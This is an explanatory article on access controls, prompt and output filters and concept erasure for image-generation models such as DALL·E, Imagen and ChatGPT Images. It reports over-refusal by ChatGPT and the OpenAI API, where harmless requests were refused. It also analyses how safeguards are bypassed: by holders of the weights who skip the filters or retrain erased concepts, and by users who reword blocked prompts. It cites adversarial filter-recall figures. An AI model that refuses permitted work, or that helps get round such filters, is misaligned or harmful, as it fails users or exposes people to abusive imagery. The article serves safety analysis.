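# Access Controls and Prompt Restrictions on Image-Generation Models, and What They Are Worth Under Full Model Access

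## What is an image-generation model, and where can its use be restricted?

An image-generation model is a computer program that produces new pictures from a typed description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are the image tool inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own computers, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. Designers, teachers and game studios use such models for ordinary work. Other people use them to make sexual pictures of someone they know, or photographs of events that never happened. Developers therefore limit who may use a model, which prompts it accepts and which pictures it returns. These limits vary widely between users. A visitor to a public demonstration may have to pick from a few approved prompts, while a business customer can write their own and a hobbyist with a downloaded copy works unsupervised.

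### From prompt to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. They make a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how Stable Diffusion links words to parts of a picture, lists three components. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, a denoising network uses those numbers as it removes the noise, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image (the "latent") because working on the pixels directly takes far more computing time. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design, along with the layers that feed the text into the denoising network.

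It is not obvious why removing noise should produce a picture of anything, and the explanation lies in the training. Developers take a captioned picture $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of the mixture. The network receives the noisy version, the value of $t$ and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. After training on a very large number of captioned pictures, the network can start from pure noise, and each correction moves that noise closer to a picture that fits the caption.

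A newer family, flow-matching models, learns a direction of travel from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. The difference matters little here. As Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, point out, both families run the same loop when someone uses them. In its simplest form, each step is

$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu_\theta(x_{\text{now}},\, t_{\text{now}},\, t_{\text{next}},\, c)$$

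where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the prompt and $\mu$ for one round of cleaning up. Some systems take another route: according to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, the company's GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 first produced a series of image tokens, small coded pieces of a picture, much as a chatbot produces text.

Weights, a prompt and some starting noise are enough to make a picture. The formula has no term for the user's identity, a list of forbidden words or a check on the result. Providers add any such checks around the loop, and whoever runs the loop decides whether to include them.

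Many of these systems can also edit a photograph that the user supplies with a prompt, changing part or all of it. In a latent diffusion model, the compression network's encoder makes this possible by turning an image $x$ into its latent $z$, which *AI-T2I* (2026) writes as $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. One simple way to edit is to add some noise to that latent and then run the denoising loop with the new prompt, so that the result keeps much of the original.

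Image editing widens the scope for misuse because an uploaded photograph can supply a likeness that the model didn't learn in training. A model may be able to draw a film star from the name alone, since its training data contained many captioned pictures of that person. It cannot draw a particular schoolteacher from her name, but it can depict her if the user uploads her photograph. The photograph and the instruction may also each seem harmless when a filter examines them separately. This is presumably why the safeguards described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* include analyzing uploaded images and prompts together.

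### The harms at issue

Most of the debate concerns three kinds of image: non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent; child sexual abuse material (CSAM); and deceptive images of real people or events. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), which announced image generation in GPT-4o, lists CSAM and sexual deepfakes among the requests the company blocks and describes tighter limits whenever a user's material includes images of real people. A deepfake is a realistic fake of a real person, place or event. Providers usually restrict other content too, such as gore, hateful imagery, encouragement of self-harm and the imitation of living artists.

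These harms differ in how much of the wrong is visible in the picture. A program can learn to recognise nudity, but the image doesn't show whether the person consented, so a provider that wants to stop NCII has to forbid a broader category, such as all sexual images of real people. The harm of a deceptive picture depends even more on context. An invented photograph of a protest can be an illustration or a forgery depending on where it appears, and OpenAI acknowledged in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that context and means of distribution greatly influence the risk. No context could make CSAM acceptable, though a program may still misjudge the apparent age of a person in the picture.

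### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard can apply to the account, the prompt, the output or the model's weights. A harmless request that breaks a provider's rules shows how these safeguards differ. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3, an image model the company retired in May 2026, includes a request for a digital painting of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby. The request broke the rules because OpenAI was trying to keep all public figures out of the model's images.

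A provider can first restrict use at the account level, by requiring a login, a payment card, proof of identity or membership of an approved organisation. OpenAI, for instance, may require a business to complete a verification procedure before its software can use the GPT Image models. These checks depend only on who the customer is, so a customer in good standing passes them whatever picture they request. Accounts also let a provider link a customer's requests over time and shut out someone who keeps making prohibited ones. OpenAI describes suspending accounts for persistent misuse as part of its monitoring for biological risks.

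The next place to restrict use is the prompt filter, which can refuse a request before the model makes an image. The crudest filters are blocklists, which reject inputs that match their entries and accept everything else, and allowlists, which accept only approved inputs. In 2023 OpenAI combined a blocklist of specific public figures with classifiers (programs trained to sort messages into permitted and forbidden) and refusals by ChatGPT itself. It also had ChatGPT rewrite prompts. In the card's example, the rewritten request asks for "a professional basketball player as a jockey", with the name removed, so the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. More recent systems rely less on lists. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before the image model receives anything, and a second model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures.

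An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew recognisable public figures even after their names had been removed from the prompt, and OpenAI published the jockey image as an example. The company therefore added an output filter, which checks the finished image before the user sees it and withholds it if it detects a public figure. This filter may block the jockey image even though its prompt was allowed. Customers of OpenAI's current API can see whether a request was blocked at the prompt or the image stage, since the error message normally labels the block as "input" or "output".

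A provider can also intervene between the prompt and the output. When the DALL·E 3 output filter detected a sexually suggestive picture, the system ran the prompt again and steered the denoising away from whatever had triggered the filter. Like the account rules and the filters, this is an interface-level restriction, meaning that it is applied around the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

A developer can also restrict what the model draws through its weights. One way is to remove certain pictures from the training data, so that the model never learns to draw their contents well. Another is to alter a finished model so that it can no longer draw a chosen subject, which researchers call concept erasure. Zheng and colleagues state the aim of erasure in terms of the loop above. At every step, the altered model should respond to the forbidden prompt as the original model would respond to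 a safe substitute, while prompts on other subjects should give the same results as before. In the jockey example, the forbidden prompt contains the player's name, and the substitute has an anonymous athlete instead. If the erasure works, the request passes the account check and the prompt filter, but the picture shows a jockey whom nobody recognises, so the output filter has nothing to block. Developers have erased unsafe content, artistic styles, identities and classes of objects in this way.

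A filter can miss violations or block requests that the provider's own rules allow. Recall, the share of truly violating cases that a filter catches, measures the first error, and the second is called over-refusal. The rules excluded the jockey, so blocking that request was not over-refusal. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* gives an example of over-refusal. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI still blocked artists' names but allowed studios' styles, yet ChatGPT sometimes refused requests in the style of the animation studio Ghibli. Because the rules change, anyone who measures a filter has to know which rule it was meant to enforce.

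### The levels of access

How many of these safeguards a user meets depends on the form in which the developer offers the model. From least access to most, the usual forms are these:

1. Chosen samples only. The developer publishes pictures that it has selected, and nobody outside can run the model.
2. Preset prompts. Visitors can run the model, but only on prompts from an allowlist.
3. Free prompts with filters. Users type what they like into an app or website, and the provider's filters decide what goes through. This is a hosted service: the model runs on the provider's computers.
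4. An API with adjustable filters. An API is an interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a hosted model. OpenAI's has a moderation setting with two values, a default and a less restrictive "low". Filtering continues under both.
5. Fine-tuning through a provider. The customer sends a small set of example pictures and the provider trains the finished model further on them. The result can be a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what the model can draw. The provider can keep both the model and the add-on on its own machines.
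6. Possession of the weights. The user has a copy of the model and can run and alter it. If anyone can download the weights, it is an open-weight model.

Other writers divide the scale differently. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels for generative AI in general: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2023) separates downloads that require approval from downloads open to everyone. One model can also be available at several levels at once. For example, OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026 both in ChatGPT and through its API (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

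This order is slightly oversimplified. A customer at the fifth level may well face stricter filters than one at the fourth, because a provider that lets people retrain its model has reason to watch them more closely. The large difference is between the fifth level and the sixth, where someone other than the provider begins to run the loop.

### Two senses of "full access"

People use "full access" in two senses, one on each side of that break. The weaker sense is free prompting with few filters, which a trusted business customer or a researcher might have, and the stronger sense is possession of the weights.

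Someone with full access in the weaker sense is still the provider's customer. The provider can log their requests, close their account, tighten the filters later, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. How much the restrictions are worth then depends on how much the remaining checks catch.

A user who has the weights can leave out the interface-level restrictions (the account rules and both kinds of filter), and no provider can recall the copy. A safeguard in the weights is downloaded with them, but the user can retrain the model. Zheng and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks their method is meant to withstand, reasoning that it can in principle bring back an erased concept. So someone who says that prompt restrictions are useless under full access and someone who says that they work tolerably well may not disagree, because they may be talking about different kinds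 of access.

A filter that is useless against someone who holds the model's weights may still prevent some misuse by people who don't, depending on who the misusers are. A casual misuser tries a harmful request on whatever tool is already open, perhaps on impulse, and gives up after a refusal or two. A determined misuser rewords the request, moves to another service, or downloads a model and learns to run and retrain it. Most cases probably fall somewhere between the two. If a refusal only sends people to another tool, the result is displacement, in which the misuse moves elsewhere but is not prevented.

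Solaiman (2025) argues in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that open weights permit the most but are not always the more dangerous form of release, because availability is different from accessibility. An open-weight model is available to everybody but may be unusable for a person without the hardware, the skill or a convenient interface. A closed model with a simple interface can reach a very large public, including bad actors. On this view, filters against casual misuse are most useful on a hosted service, because casual misusers already use it. That advantage shrinks once somebody puts a simple website in front of an open-weight model, since using the site takes no more skill than using ChatGPT.

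## Why does a public demonstration restrict prompts when fuller access does not?

Providers have generally put the tightest limits on the people they know least about. An anonymous visitor to a web page has signed nothing and has no account to lose, so the provider can control little except what the visitor enters. A business customer has a contract and an account, and the provider may let that customer write free-form prompts or even choose how strict some of the filters are. This practice dates from 2021 and 2022, when OpenAI and Google first demonstrated their image models to the public.

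### From menus to free text

OpenAI announced the first DALL·E in January 2021 on a web page where readers could change parts of preset captions but could not type their own. A reader could choose a giraffe made of robot, then swap the robot for an octopus or an eel, and the pictures changed to match. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the model made 512 images for each caption, and a second program called CLIP ranked them by how well they fit the text. Readers saw the top 32. OpenAI's staff hand-picked only the thumbnails and some standalone images.

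OpenAI had made these pictures beforehand, so a visitor who clicked through the menus was seeing chosen samples arranged to look like preset prompts, not running DALL·E. Using the page evidently felt like running the model. VentureBeat invited its readers to try "a controlled demo", and more than a year later Engadget's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produces fantastical images of most anything you can imagine* described a model that anybody had been able to play with on OpenAI's website.

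With DALL·E 2, in April 2022, OpenAI did the reverse and let a very small group type what they liked, subject to filters. Analytics India Magazine put the limit at 400 "trusted users": 200 OpenAI employees, a few researchers, ten creatives and 165 "company friends", including board members and some Microsoft staff. OpenAI gave a figure of 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). If both figures are right, the 200 are probably the original 400 minus the employees, and most of them were friends of the company. OpenAI seems to have trusted these users largely because someone at the company knew them.

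The first figures on how these people behaved came on 18 May, when DALL·E's product manager reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) that users had made over 3 million images. Less than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. That works out to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. Jang didn't say how many images users downloaded or shared, but even if it was all 3 million, there would have been around 450 confirmed violations at most. OpenAI deactivated an account for each one.

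That rate is low, but it describes a hand-picked group working behind filters, and OpenAI had also asked them not to share realistic pictures containing faces. It excludes violations that nobody flagged, pictures that users viewed but didn't download or share, and requests that the filters refused. It therefore doesn't measure how often the general public would misuse the model, or what the model could draw.

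Google was more cautious with Imagen, which it presented in May 2022 without releasing the code or a public demonstration. On *Imagen*, the web page that accompanied the paper, Google Research gave several reasons, including the risk of misuse and problems with the training data. The team had filtered part of the data, but had also used LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In early tests, Imagen leaned towards people with lighter skin and towards Western gender stereotypes when it drew people at work. It also drew people poorly, and human raters preferred its images significantly more often when they contained no people. So Google was worried about what the model might show ordinary users, as well as about deliberate misuse.

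The same web page nevertheless had a menu headed "Click on a word below and Imagen!" Visitors could choose a photo or an oil painting, one of five animals, a cowboy hat or sunglasses, a red shirt or a leather jacket, one of three activities and one of three places. This allowed 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 captions, all describing an animal in clothes. Google evidently didn't count the menu as a demonstration, presumably because the pictures had been made in advance, as OpenAI's had been.

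OpenAI meanwhile let in more people, adding up to 1,000 a week from May. In July, as it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), it started inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling extra credits. It dropped the waiting list in September, by which time more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. OpenAI said the preview had helped it learn how to improve its filters, and at least one rule got stricter as access widened. In June the technology writer Casey Newton, in Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, found no prohibition on trying to depict public figures. By the July launch, OpenAI was rejecting such attempts, along with uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces.

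Google first let the public try Imagen that November, in an app called AI Test Kitchen. It had launched the app in August to collect feedback on its language model LaMDA, and 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) reported that two image tools would follow. Neither tool accepted general requests. In City Dreamer, a user named a theme, such as pumpkins or denim, and Imagen drew the buildings of a city in that theme, always as small isometric models like those in the game SimCity. In Wobble, the user chose a material for a cartoon monster (clay, felt, marzipan or rubber), dressed it and made it dance.

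Google's product director Josh Woodward told The Verge, in *Google's text-to-image AI model Imagen* (2022), that the app existed to gather feedback and find out how people would break the systems. The LaMDA version had already shown a weakness when people asked for descriptions of particular places. Woodward gave the example of Tulsa, Oklahoma, where there was severe racial violence in the 1920s. A description of the city may be offensive if it omits the violence, but the user may not have wanted it included. A list of forbidden words would not have caught this problem, because "Tulsa" is an innocent word.

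### Why a menu is such a strong restriction

A menu is effective because it limits users to a set of prompts small enough to check in full. If a caption has three slots with ten options each, there are 1,000 possible prompts. An employee can read them all in an afternoon and remove any that look bad. The employee can also check the results. Four pictures for each prompt makes 4,000 pictures, which would take about eleven hours to review at ten seconds each. Google's 360 captions would take about four hours.

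Free text allows no such review. OpenAI mentioned that a caption for the first DALL·E could run to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 16,384. The number of captions of full length is therefore

$$16{,}384^{256} \approx 10^{1079}$$

Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to list. A provider that accepts free text therefore needs a blocklist or a classifier to screen prompts nobody has seen before, and both make mistakes. Newton reports, for example, that DALL·E 2's blocklist contained "shooting", which also appears in harmless requests for a shooting star or a basketball player shooting from the free-throw line.

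A menu of fixed prompts blocks any request the provider didn't foresee, so even a simple menu can stop nearly all harmful requests. A blocklist on free text lets unforeseen requests through, so the provider has to keep fixing it. But the menu also blocks almost every legitimate request. As a filter, it would have close to perfect recall and an over-refusal rate of nearly 100%, which no one would tolerate in a product they were paying for.

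There is a complication, which is that reviewing the prompts is not quite the same as reviewing the pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so a harmless caption can occasionally yield a bad picture, and a handful of good results doesn't rule this out. Suppose a reviewer looks at $m$ pictures from one caption and finds nothing wrong. The highest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that satisfies

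$$(1-p)^m = 0.05$$

For four clean pictures this gives $p \approx 0.53$, so the caption could still produce a bad picture about half the time. For 512 clean pictures, the number OpenAI made per caption, it gives about 0.006. A provider can avoid relying on this estimate by generating the pictures once, checking them and showing everyone the same ones. This is safer still, but visitors then see only pictures made in advance.

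City Dreamer falls somewhere in between. The Verge's reporter suggested "the color blerg" as a theme, so users could apparently type any word into the slot, and Google can't have reviewed them all. The template around the slot kept the results tame. A toy-like isometric building is hard to pass off as a photograph of a real event, and it has no room for a recognisable person. But the template couldn't remove the difficulty Woodward described with Tulsa, because a single open slot lets in place names and everything people associate with them.

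### How little a clean demonstration reveals

The charming, well-made animals on the first DALL·E page are weak evidence that the model is good or safe, because OpenAI selected what to show both when it wrote the captions and when it ranked the results.

A reader who only clicked on the menus would have learned little about how often the model failed or what made it fail. The ranking could hide most failures. If only one picture in ten fitted its caption, 512 attempts would produce about 51 good ones, more than enough to fill the 32 places on the page. If CLIP ranked them perfectly, a model that failed nine times out of ten would look flawless. CLIP's ranking is imperfect, and plenty of odd teapots did reach the page, but OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of ranking can have "a dramatic impact on sample quality". It also wrote that the success rate dropped sharply as captions named more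 objects, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures at all.

The choice of captions matters more for safety. In *What type of giraffe would you like today?*, an AI Weirdness post from the week after the announcement, Janelle Shane pointed out that there was a good reason the captions were all about animals, food and household items. A model trained on a lot of unfiltered web material could very likely draw violent scenes, illustrate racist descriptions or show bias when asked for a "doctor" or "manager". OpenAI's page also included clothes, landmarks and the head of a well-known figure, but Shane's point holds. Given a harmless caption, such as one about capybaras in wizard hats, a model that would draw anything might produce the same images as a model that could draw nothing harmful.

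The DALL·E 2 preview let outsiders try their own prompts, but most people still saw only what those outsiders chose to post. When The Conversation looked at a claim in 2022 that DALL·E 2 had a secret language, claims about the model were very hard to verify, because only a few researchers and creative workers could use it and people had selected the circulating pictures from many. Shocking and delightful pictures on social media are therefore equally poor guides to the typical result.

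Letting everyone prompt freely is more informative, but users still reach the model only through its filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Of the 3,112 images generated, 685 broke the rules, but only 27 of those would have got past the filters. A person using the website would have rightly concluded that the system was well-behaved, but would have had a poor idea of how the model behaves without the filters.

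The distinction between a model and the service around it matters most when people can reach the model in several ways. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and the businesses that supply generative AI, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI offered both through its DreamStudio website and as a download. Anyone who judged the model by the website would also have been judging Stability AI's account rules and filters.

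### Why known customers get more freedom

A restriction that makes sense for anonymous visitors can make a tool useless for professionals. *Surreal or too real?* (2022), an NPR story on Michigan Public's site, reported that surgeons had used DALL·E to show patients how their bodies might look after an operation. A filter strict enough for a public website could easily mistake such a picture for nudity or gore. Horror films, war games and anatomy lessons raise the same problem. To sell to these customers, providers have to allow some images of wounds.

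One answer is to let customers adjust the filter, as Google does for Imagen on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses and software developers. A classifier gives each image a confidence score for certain kinds of harmful content, and Google blocks the image if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless pictures. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three levels. "Block low and above" is the strictest, because even a low score is enough to block an image. "Block medium and above" is the default. "Block only high" lets the most through, and Google warns that it may increase objectionable content.

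A separate setting lets the customer allow people of all ages in images, allow only adults (including celebrities), or exclude people and faces entirely. The default is all ages for Imagen 4 and adults only for most of the other models. Customers can use the setting to tighten restrictions as well as loosen them. A furniture shop that doesn't need people in its pictures can exclude them, which makes its system stricter than an ordinary chatbot user's. A maker of school uniforms, by contrast, needs to show children. Both businesses know what their pictures are for, and Google can't know this in advance, which is an argument for letting them set the limit.

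Google doesn't give customers every control, however. In Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, it tells customers who want to change a safety threshold to ask their account team, although it also says they can set the blocking level themselves. Probably some changes are open to everyone and others need approval. The list of error codes supports this reading. One code covers pictures of children that a customer's settings or "allowlisting" don't permit, so whether a request succeeds can depend on which customers Google has approved. An allowlist of customers therefore partly replaces the allowlist of prompts used in a public demonstration.

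OpenAI offers less choice, with only two moderation settings in its image API. It says the default is meant to limit "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content". That suggests the "low" setting mainly relaxes these age-related limits, though OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. When it brought image generation to the API in April 2025, it wrote in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* that the safeguards were the same as in ChatGPT, plus the moderation setting.

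Some customers doubt that paying for fuller access gave them more freedom. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that gpt-image-2, with moderation set to "low", refused requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. In *DALL-E API*, another thread on the forum, a developer reported that the older DALL·E models, which did not accept the moderation setting, refused innocent-looking prompts. These are anecdotes from frustrated users, and ChatGPT may have succeeded because it reworded the prompts, but they suggest that fuller access does not guarantee a looser filter.

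Research is another reason to lift restrictions. Someone who wants to know what a model can draw learns little from a refusal, since the refusal comes from the filter. OpenAI could report those 685 violating images only because its testers counted what the model produced before the filters removed anything. An outside auditor without such access would have to infer the model's behaviour from the images that got past the filters. Google's Imagen team wrote in 2022 that it would look for a way to balance the value of outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access. NPR reported complaints from academics that OpenAI's secrecy about its training data kept outsiders from working out where harmful stereotypes came from. More freedom to prompt would have helped them find the stereotypes but not trace where they came from.

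A public demonstration also leaves the provider less able to act after a bad request. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes grading access to AI by the user's purpose, summarises researcher Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access, in which the developer offers a model's abilities only through an interface it controls. The developer then doesn't have to block every bad request, because it can allow a doubtful one and close the account if a pattern appears. That is hardly an option with an anonymous visitor, who can reload the page and start again.

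Contracts also move some of the safety work to the customer. Google's acceptable use policy forbids certain uses, and Google advises businesses that build on Imagen to assess the risks of their application, consider safeguards, run their own safety tests and monitor content. This makes it harder for a business that publishes an offensive picture to claim it wasn't warned. The arrangement is convenient for Google, but it is also reasonable up to a point, because the business knows whether its users are surgeons or schoolchildren. However, the advice alone doesn't ensure that the business will do the testing.

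### When the customer is not the user

With each of these steps the provider relies more on the user and less on control of the input. A little arithmetic shows when that is a fair exchange. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful and $r$ the filter's recall. If every harmful request that gets past the filter produces a harmful picture, then the share of all requests that end in one is

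$$h \times (1 - r)$$

Suppose that 1% of requests from the general public are harmful and a strict filter catches 99% of them. One request in 10,000 then ends badly. Suppose next that the provider admits only vetted customers, of whose requests 0.1% are harmful, and loosens the filter until it catches 90%. The result is again one in 10,000. The vetting has paid for the looser filter, and legitimate customers meet fewer refusals. (The numbers are invented. No provider has published both quantities for the public and for business customers.)

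If one of these customers builds an app on the API and opens it to everybody, the requests again come from the general public, so $h$ returns to 1%. The filter still catches only 90%, so one request in 1,000 is harmful and gets through, ten times as many as before. The provider trusted the customer, but neither knows the app's users. The rate rises even though nobody has broken into anything or lied on a form.

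Businesses commonly use image APIs to build tools for their own users. In April 2025, OpenAI said that the design company Canva was exploring how to use its model in tools for Canva's 230 million users. OpenAI can check Canva's identity and read its contract, but it can't vet 230 million people. It has to rely on Canva, or any smaller and less careful customer, to add its own filters, keep records and shut out abusers. According to *OpenAI Image Format (Image)*, a third-party guide to the interface by AI Router, a customer may attach an identifier for each end user, which helps OpenAI tell an abuser from the thousands of innocent users on the same account. But the field is optional, and without it OpenAI may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and cutting off the whole business.

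The arithmetic also holds only if vetting lowers $h$. Vetting may not lower it much if it only confirms that a company exists, and it fails completely when someone else obtains a trusted customer's credentials. Even a sincere customer can change its mind about what to make. Vetting by acquaintance, as in the early DALL·E 2 preview, is presumably more reliable, but it can't be extended to large numbers of users. When OpenAI announced that it would admit up to a million more people, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid told NPR that deeply troubling examples were only a matter of time.

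Closing an account after abuse protects the next victim, but it does very little for someone whose sexual image is already circulating at school or at work, or to undo the harm from a forged photograph published on the eve of an election. Logs and contracts are better suited to repeated or commercial abuse, which forms a detectable pattern, than to a single picture that does all its damage at once. A provider that took this into account would keep the filters for sexual images of real people strict for everyone, including customers it knew well, and loosen the filters for cartoon violence.

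### Safety, cost and publicity

Providers describe restrictions as safety measures, and often they are, but restrictions also save money and let providers control what the public sees. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

Cost is the easiest reason to identify, because it limits the number of pictures regardless of what they show. Testers of DALL·E 2 could make 50 requests a day. Platformer reported that in June 2022 OpenAI cut the number of pictures per request from ten to six so that more people could have access. According to NPR, company officials worried that the servers would crash if too many people used the model at once. A long waiting list can therefore reflect caution or a shortage of computers, and in 2022 it probably reflected both. Menus save even more, because a gallery of ready-made pictures costs almost nothing to show to a million visitors, while a free-text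 demonstration has to run the model for each of them.

It is harder to tell whether publicity was a motive. NPR observed that DALL·E's exclusivity created a buzz, with droves of people trying to get in. That gave OpenAI less reason than usual to hurry, but it doesn't show that the company kept people out in order to attract them. The ranking of 512 pictures was plainly about quality, since CLIP scored how well a picture matched its caption, not whether it was harmful. OpenAI didn't claim in its January 2021 post that the menus were there for safety. It wrote only that models like DALL·E could have significant effects on society and that it planned to study them. Shane's explanation for the harmless captions is plausible, but it was an outsider's inference.

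With Imagen, the reasons for restricting prompts overlap almost completely. KRDO, a Colorado television station, noted that neither Imagen's project page nor DALL·E 2's showed any realistic-looking people. Leaving people out of Imagen's menu of prompts made deepfakes impossible, kept Google clear of the biases it had found, and happened to avoid the subject that the model drew worst. TechRadar's *I tried Google's text-to-image AI, and I was shocked by the results* attributed the few handpicked options to Google's safety concerns and approved of them. That may well be right, but a company that cared about its reputation and not about safety would have chosen the same options.

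One rough test of whether safety explains a restriction is whether the restriction is wider than the danger. A ban on realistic faces closely fits the danger of deepfakes, and so does Google's decision to make City Dreamer draw toy buildings. A menu with no empty landscapes or bowls of fruit excludes many harmless pictures. Safety can't fully explain such a menu unless the provider had no filter it trusted and preferred to allow only what it had checked, which was not unreasonable in 2022.

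It is hard to tell from the timing why OpenAI ended DALL·E's waiting list. The company attributed the decision to better filters and new ways of detecting misuse. But it had been charging for the service since July and was already testing an API with several customers, and by November The Verge described OpenAI and Stability AI as rushing to commercialise their image models. Better filters and commercial pressure would each have led the company to open access that autumn, and its announcements don't show how much each contributed.

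## How do prompt and output filters work, and how much do they stop?

The recall figures in the comparison between the general public and vetted customers were invented, but OpenAI published real ones for ChatGPT's image tool in April and September 2026, along with an outline of how its filters fit together. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, using prompts it wrote to challenge the filters. They therefore indicate how much the filters catch when faced with such prompts, but not how often ordinary users make harmful requests.

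### A request's path through the filters

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks ChatGPT to turn him into a vampire for a party invitation. In the system OpenAI described for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the request first goes to the prompt filter, which should allow an image of a vampire.

Next, a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, checks the text and the photograph. It would stop the job if, say, the user had asked for graphic injuries on the real person in the photograph.

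The image model then generates the picture of the vampire, and the same reasoning model acts as the output filter. If the picture is too gory, the user gets nothing, although OpenAI has already used the computing power to make it.

Account suspension, the last step, can come much later, once automated systems and human reviewers find a pattern of misuse in past conversations. OpenAI acts on CSAM without waiting for a pattern. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes comparing every uploaded image with known CSAM. When OpenAI confirms a match, it rejects the image, bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

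Checking the prompt first saves money because the system doesn't generate an image for a refused request. Using a reasoning model for moderation is expensive. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI's announcement of a set of open-weight moderation models, reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of the company's total computing power in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and sends only that content to the reasoning model.

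Training an output filter to recognize violations is difficult. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a classifier from the image-reading part of CLIP, the program that had ranked the first DALL·E's pictures, and a small model that scored its output for sexual content. Early versions did badly when only a small area of the picture was offensive. On a test of 64 hard examples, many of them of this kind, the classifier caught one. OpenAI then made new training pictures by pasting a piece of a sexual image over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless pieces into other pictures so that the classifier wouldn't learn to detect the pasting instead of the sexual content. After this and several other improvements, the classifier caught 50 of the 64, and false alarms on a separate test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

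### What each filter caught

In the April 2026 test, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The company then calculated that the prompt filter would have stopped 529 of the 685, the output filter 598, and the two together 658.

Subtracting these from 685 gives the number of violating pictures that a user would have seen under each arrangement:

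| Filters in use | Violating pictures shown | Share of all 3,112 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 22.0% |
| Prompt filter only | 156 | 5.0% |
| Output filter only | 87 | 2.8% |
| Both | 27 | 0.9% |

The output filter works better than the prompt filter, as one would expect, since it checks the picture itself rather than the request. It caught 598 pictures and missed 87. The prompt filter is still worth keeping, because it caught 60 of those 87, which cuts the number that get through by more than two thirds.

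Two filters help each other most when they make different mistakes. The prompt filter missed 22.8% of the violations and the output filter 12.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss

$$0.228 \times 0.127 \approx 0.029$$

of the 685, or about 20 pictures. The real number was 27, so the filters do have some weaknesses in common, though not many, considering that one company built both to enforce the same policies.

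OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the adversarial prompts had a safe outcome. That figure overstates how much the filters did, since 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures broke no rule to begin with. The filters' combined recall, the share of rule-breaking pictures they caught, was 96.1%. Even that depends on the grader, which may have missed the same kinds of violations that the filters miss. With a sample this small, 27 failures are also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.3%.

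More seriously, OpenAI didn't report how many of the 2,427 harmless pictures the filters would have blocked. A filter that blocked every picture would have had perfect recall on this test.

### Protection in the model and protection around it

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request and can search the web before generating a picture. OpenAI trained it to respond to harmful requests with harmless pictures, an approach it calls Safe Completions. With the same prompts, 464 of 6,944 pictures (6.7%) broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in "instant" mode. The thinking-mode sample is larger because OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough violations to measure recall. The filters missed 58 of the 464 violations, so 0.8% of all the pictures were violations that would have reached the user.

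That final result is practically the same as in instant mode, which relies heavily on its filters. Thinking mode makes fewer bad pictures but filters them less successfully. Its combined recall was 87.5%, compared with 96.1% in instant mode, and its prompt filter's recall was 47.8%, compared with 77.2%.

The filters' recall probably fell because the training had dealt with the blatant requests, which are also the easiest to filter, and left the subtle ones. The filters themselves hadn't necessarily got worse. If recall had stayed at 96.1%, thinking mode would have let through only about 0.26% of pictures, a third of the actual rate. One therefore can't estimate how well a filter and a safer model work together by measuring the filter on a different model and multiplying the two benefits.

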